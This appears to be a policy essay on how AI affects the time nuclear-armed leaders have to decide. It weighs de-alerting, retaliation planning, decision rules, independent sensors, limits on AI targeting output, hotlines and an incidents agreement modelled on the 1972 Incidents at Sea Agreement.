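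It is less clear whether vague wording wins more signatures. The United States published a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 that included the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The revised version that November omitted the promise, presumably to attract more countries, and Horowitz puts the number of endorsements at sixty. But about as many countries endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and it did contain the nuclear promise. China endorsed neither document. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. These few cases suggest that the politics at the time may matter more than how demanding the text is.

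The 2022 promises extend to "informing" a decision, so critics are only partly right that the pledges leave out warning and advice. They are right about the Biden-Xi understanding, the only one of these nuclear pledges that Washington and Beijing share. This omission will matter more if the Pentagon builds the software that Agahi describes, which would combine warning data from many sources. A president could rely on such a system for everything he or she knows about an attack and still comply with the understanding.

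Verification is the harder problem, because whether a weapon waits for human approval may be a matter of policy. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. An inspector who examined one of these drones would learn its capabilities but not how its users will order it to operate in a war.

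Checking how long a person thinks would be harder still, since a commander could allow an hour in every exercise and 20 seconds in a crisis. A government can have difficulty enforcing even its own rules. In October 2026, GAO found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO could question the officials in charge of those projects, which Chinese or Russian inspectors could not do.

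## Ways to protect time for deliberation

A government can give its decision makers more time by changing how ready its missiles are, how it makes the decision, or how it deals with a rival's forces. Promises of human control rarely add time. Most of these ideas are older than modern AI, but concern about AI has revived them. For example, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) urges nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning.

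### Taking missiles off high alert

To de-alert a missile, a state makes a physical change that crews must reverse before they can fire it. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, list methods such as removing guidance units, storing warheads elsewhere or covering silos with several metres of soil. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* recommends the simpler step of using the safety switch in each American silo that stops launch commands from reaching the missile while maintenance crews are at work. If the President ordered crews to turn all these switches, someone would have to visit each silo to make its missile usable again. Estimates of the time needed to do this for the whole force range from about half a day to several days.

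In the formula D = W − (s + v + t), this deliberately increases t, the time for sending and carrying out orders. With a 30-minute window and a t of 12 hours, nobody could fire the silo missiles before impact. Leaders therefore cannot launch those missiles on a false alarm and have to choose a response with a longer window, such as retaliating from submarines. If the other side's leaders can see preparations for an attack, they gain time too, because these missiles would take at least half a day to prepare.

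The usual objection to lower alert rates is that re-alerting in a crisis could become a race. Brown and Lewis report that the Obama administration considered lower rates in 2010 and decided against them, because an adversary might attack before the missiles were ready again. The danger depends on how far ahead one side could get. Suppose one side needs *a* hours to re-alert, and its rival notices after *n* hours and then needs *b* hours to do the same. The first side will be ready *n* + *b* − *a* hours before its rival. If both need 12 hours and the rival notices after one, the lead is one hour. If the rival needs three days instead, the lead is 61 hours, which might tempt the first side to attack.

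The *Hair Trigger Alert Policy Brief* replies that a state has no reason to rush its missiles back onto alert once it has removed launch on warning from its war plans. This is true if the government keeps to its plans, but a rival cannot read them, and a frightened president could change them. The Union of Concerned Scientists would also retire the silo missiles, which would leave none to put back on alert. An article in War on the Rocks objects that this would leave the country relying on submarines, because bombers could take 48 hours to arm and might not survive an attack. This objection would be stronger if AI made submarines easier to find.

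An opinion article from CSIS argues that if the United States stored its warheads at three bases, an attacker could destroy them with far fewer weapons and aim the rest at bombers and submarines. The argument is much weaker against safety switches, which would leave the missiles spread across hundreds of silos.

CSIS also doubts that rivals would follow an American example, but the Soviet Union did so soon after President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert in September 1991. UNIDIR's *Reducing alert rates of nuclear weapons*, a 2012 study from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes other reductions in readiness. NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft once needed only minutes to get ready, but by 2002 they needed months. Since 1998, British submarines on patrol have needed days of notice to fire. Most of these changes came when the Cold War had just ended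 and few people expected an attack, so they are weak evidence of what China or Russia would do now.

### Planning to retaliate later

A president could gain more time by changing war plans than by changing missiles. Brown and Lewis want the President to order the armed forces to plan and train for retaliation days after an attack. Some submarines would stay on alert so that the President could first confirm the attack's size and origin. The delay lengthens W, because the response no longer has to come before the warheads land. Christopher Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, likewise wanted to shift the debate from alert levels to the time leaders effectively have.

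Defenders of prompt launch answer that the option deters an attack even if a president never intends to use it. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, many of them dislike launch on warning as a policy and would reduce mistakes by adding sensors instead. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack while keeping the ability to do it. This compromise may fail in a real alarm because officers still rehearse the fast procedure and will probably do what they have rehearsed.

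Waiting makes sense only for a state whose forces and leaders would survive an attack. Making forces more survivable lengthens W, but it is expensive. The 2010 review promised to study new ways of basing land missiles, but Brown and Lewis doubted that the Air Force could afford mobile missiles.

A state can also reduce its rival's time to decide by building missile defences, since the rival may fear that the few missiles it has left after an attack would not get through. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked China, Russia and the United States to forgo massive investments in such defences. The United States is instead expanding its defences through President Trump's "Golden Dome" programme. Its supporters could reply that a defence gives American leaders more time, because they would have less to fear from waiting.

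### Rules for the decision itself

Other proposals try to make better use of D. In NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, suggests that a president be required to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons when the decision is not urgent. The Nobel Laureate Assembly wants a "two-person rule" for every decision to use nuclear weapons. Finding a second person could take all three minutes that the leader had in the earlier example of a submarine's missile.

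Post's version avoids that problem, but a president could get around it by calling any decision urgent. Congress could define "urgent" narrowly, for instance by limiting it to decisions about a confirmed attack already on its way. Presidents would probably resist. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that commanders welcome safeguards that protect their control but often resist checks on their own orders, and that these checks typically need their agreement.

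Adding an explicit option to wait would take no extra time, and in Weiner's survey more people declined to launch when declining was on the list. To be taken as seriously as three detailed strike plans, the option would need to include specific steps, such as moving the leadership to safety, sending more submarines to sea and setting a time to reassess. The best objection is that whoever gives the briefing could still make waiting sound weak.

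Requiring independent sensors to confirm a warning increases v, the time for verification. The United States already does this for attacks on its own territory, so the task is to keep the second sensor independent when software combines the data. Confirmation takes a few minutes, which a leader facing an attack from a nearby submarine may not have. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, also proposes keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and banning AI from selecting nuclear targets. The ban would give up some of the hours that General Cotton hoped to save in drafting options, and a president could have spent those hours deliberating.

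The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a minimum standard for AI advice. Leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. A commander could apply this standard to targeting staff by limiting how many targets the software proposes. Ten officers working eight hours, with half an hour for each target, could check 160 a day, so the software should propose no more than that. The limit would let some moving targets escape. It would also fail if officers still approved each target in 20 seconds, so someone would have to test them by planting deliberate mistakes among the proposals.

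NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. US defence secretary Dick Cheney commissioned an early review of this kind in 1990. A new one could measure how long officers take to check an AI warning and how often the emergency call reaches the right advisers. Much of the result would be secret, so the review would help a state correct its own mistakes more than it would reassure rivals.

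### Slowing both sides down

The Nobel Laureate Assembly wants more secure communication lines between nuclear-armed states, and the European Leadership Network wants governments to test their hotlines regularly and agree on procedures for incidents involving AI. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States pursue crisis-management arrangements with both China and Russia. A call uses up some of D, but it can lengthen W if the answer convinces leaders that they can safely wait. The rival may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to call him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

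An agreed pause would work like the halt that ended the flash crash. After an unexplained clash between uncrewed craft, both sides would hold their fire for, say, two hours, adding that time to W. There seems to be no detailed proposal for such a pause between armed forces, perhaps because either side could use it to move its weapons into better positions. A pause that covered only uncrewed craft in a small area might be easier to accept.

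Governments could also tell each other in advance about exercises with autonomous systems. The European Leadership Network models this proposal on the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe and North America announce large military exercises and consult when tension rises. Officers who see unusual movements could then assess them faster by checking them against an announced exercise. But a state preparing an attack can lie. In early 2022 Russia described its build-up around Ukraine as exercises, and it did not answer when Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask for an explanation.

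### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The 1972 agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other and signal their intentions. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and pilots could not make mock attacks on them. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

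Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued even when relations were bad. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article. Horowitz more cautiously says it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The general improvement in relations in the early 1970s may deserve some of the credit. The agreement didn't prevent every deliberate collision. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

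Horowitz's version would encourage states to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident is less likely to look like an attack. He thinks it would work best in peacetime. A captain can see a gun turn towards the ship but not how much autonomy a drone has, and it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. States may also refuse to share information that could help a rival build better weapons.

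Rules about distance would avoid some of these difficulties, because both sides can measure distance. If an officer needs two minutes to understand what an approaching craft is doing, an uncrewed boat travelling at 20 metres a second should stay at least 2.4 kilometres away, and a drone flying at 60 metres a second at least 7.2 kilometres. The 1972 agreement set no fixed distance and relied on crews to judge what "well clear" meant.

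*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, gives a fairly hopeful assessment of agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for rules made now to stay relevant for years. That seems more plausible for doctrine and training than for a drone whose owner can change its behaviour overnight with a software update. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), Shanahan said he hoped the next meeting between Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 understanding on human control into concrete measures.

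### Acting alone and checking others

A government can adopt most of these measures without its rival's consent, but those are often the hardest for the rival to check.

| Measure | Effect on the formula | Can one state do it alone? | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switches on silo missiles | Raises t, and lengthens the rival's W | Yes | Very little without inspectors at the silos |
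| Warheads in storage | Raises t, and lengthens the rival's W | Yes, at more risk | Inspectors could count warheads, and satellites might see convoys |
| Plans to retaliate days later | Lengthens W | Yes | Exercises might give some indication |
| More survivable forces | Lengthens W | Yes | Numbers of submarines and launchers, but not where they are |
| Consultation and an option to wait | Better use of D | Yes | Almost nothing |
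| Independent sensors | Raises v | Yes | Some of it, if states shared warning data |
| Limits on AI output | Better use of D | Yes | Approval records, if a state released them |
| Hotlines | Uses some of D, but may lengthen W | No | Regular test calls |
| Notice and rules for incidents | Shortens v or lengthens W | No | Recordings and observers |

De-alerting measures that are easier to reverse are harder to verify. Crews could reverse a safety switch within a day or so, but satellites cannot detect it. Inspectors could confirm that a warehouse holds warheads, but storing them there creates a concentrated target, which is CSIS's concern. Since the New START treaty expired in February 2026, no treaty gives American and Russian inspectors access to each other's silos.

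Official statements are a poor guide to missile readiness. A Russian commander said in 2009 that at least 96 per cent of his missile systems could be ready within several dozen seconds. UNIDIR found that Russian officials used several terms for readiness without defining them. It estimated that only about 15 per cent of one type of mobile missile was on alert.

Shared warning data would let each side check its alarms against the other's sensors. The American and Russian presidents agreed in 1998 to exchange such data and considered a joint centre for it. Brown and Lewis report that the centre never opened and that the Obama administration had little success reviving the idea.

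Regular reports would be easier to arrange. Williams (2026), in *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, proposes a voluntary template for nuclear-armed states to describe how they manage the risks of new technology without revealing the systems themselves. Kimball wants them to report to a standing group of government experts, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits. The United States and Russia both affirmed human control in their reports to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the passages Kimball quotes do not mention time. A template could include the number of minutes a state's procedures reserve for checking a warning. Other states could not verify this number, but officials would at least have to work it out.

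### Which remedies fit which view

If an opponent's AI causes the time pressure, survivable forces matter most, because they let leaders wait no matter how fast the opponent acts. Hotlines, notification about automated systems and an incidents agreement would also be worth a lot of diplomatic effort. Limits on a state's own targeting software would look risky, since they might slow that state down while its enemy sped up.

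Someone who thinks AI doesn't change the time leaders have to decide, or adds to it, would put more effort into warning software with an independent check. They might also favour dropping launch on warning, since that gains more time than faster analysis does.

If the time pressure comes from a state's own side, the best remedies are to limit output, add reviewers and stop counting approvals. An incidents agreement with the adversary would do little to reduce pressure from an officer's own commander, such as a demand for 1,000 targets by morning.

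Several measures make sense on all three views: a written option to wait, consultation when a decision is not urgent, independent sensors, fail-safe reviews and tested hotlines. They cost little and do not depend on a rival's restraint, although a hotline works only if the rival answers. Plans to retaliate later also help on all three views, but only for a state with forces that can survive an attack. The case for de-alerting is less settled because it depends on how likely a re-alerting race is and whether the rival would also de-alert.

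Limits on AI output are worthwhile on every view for fixed targets, but not for urgent self-defence, such as a ship's missile defences.
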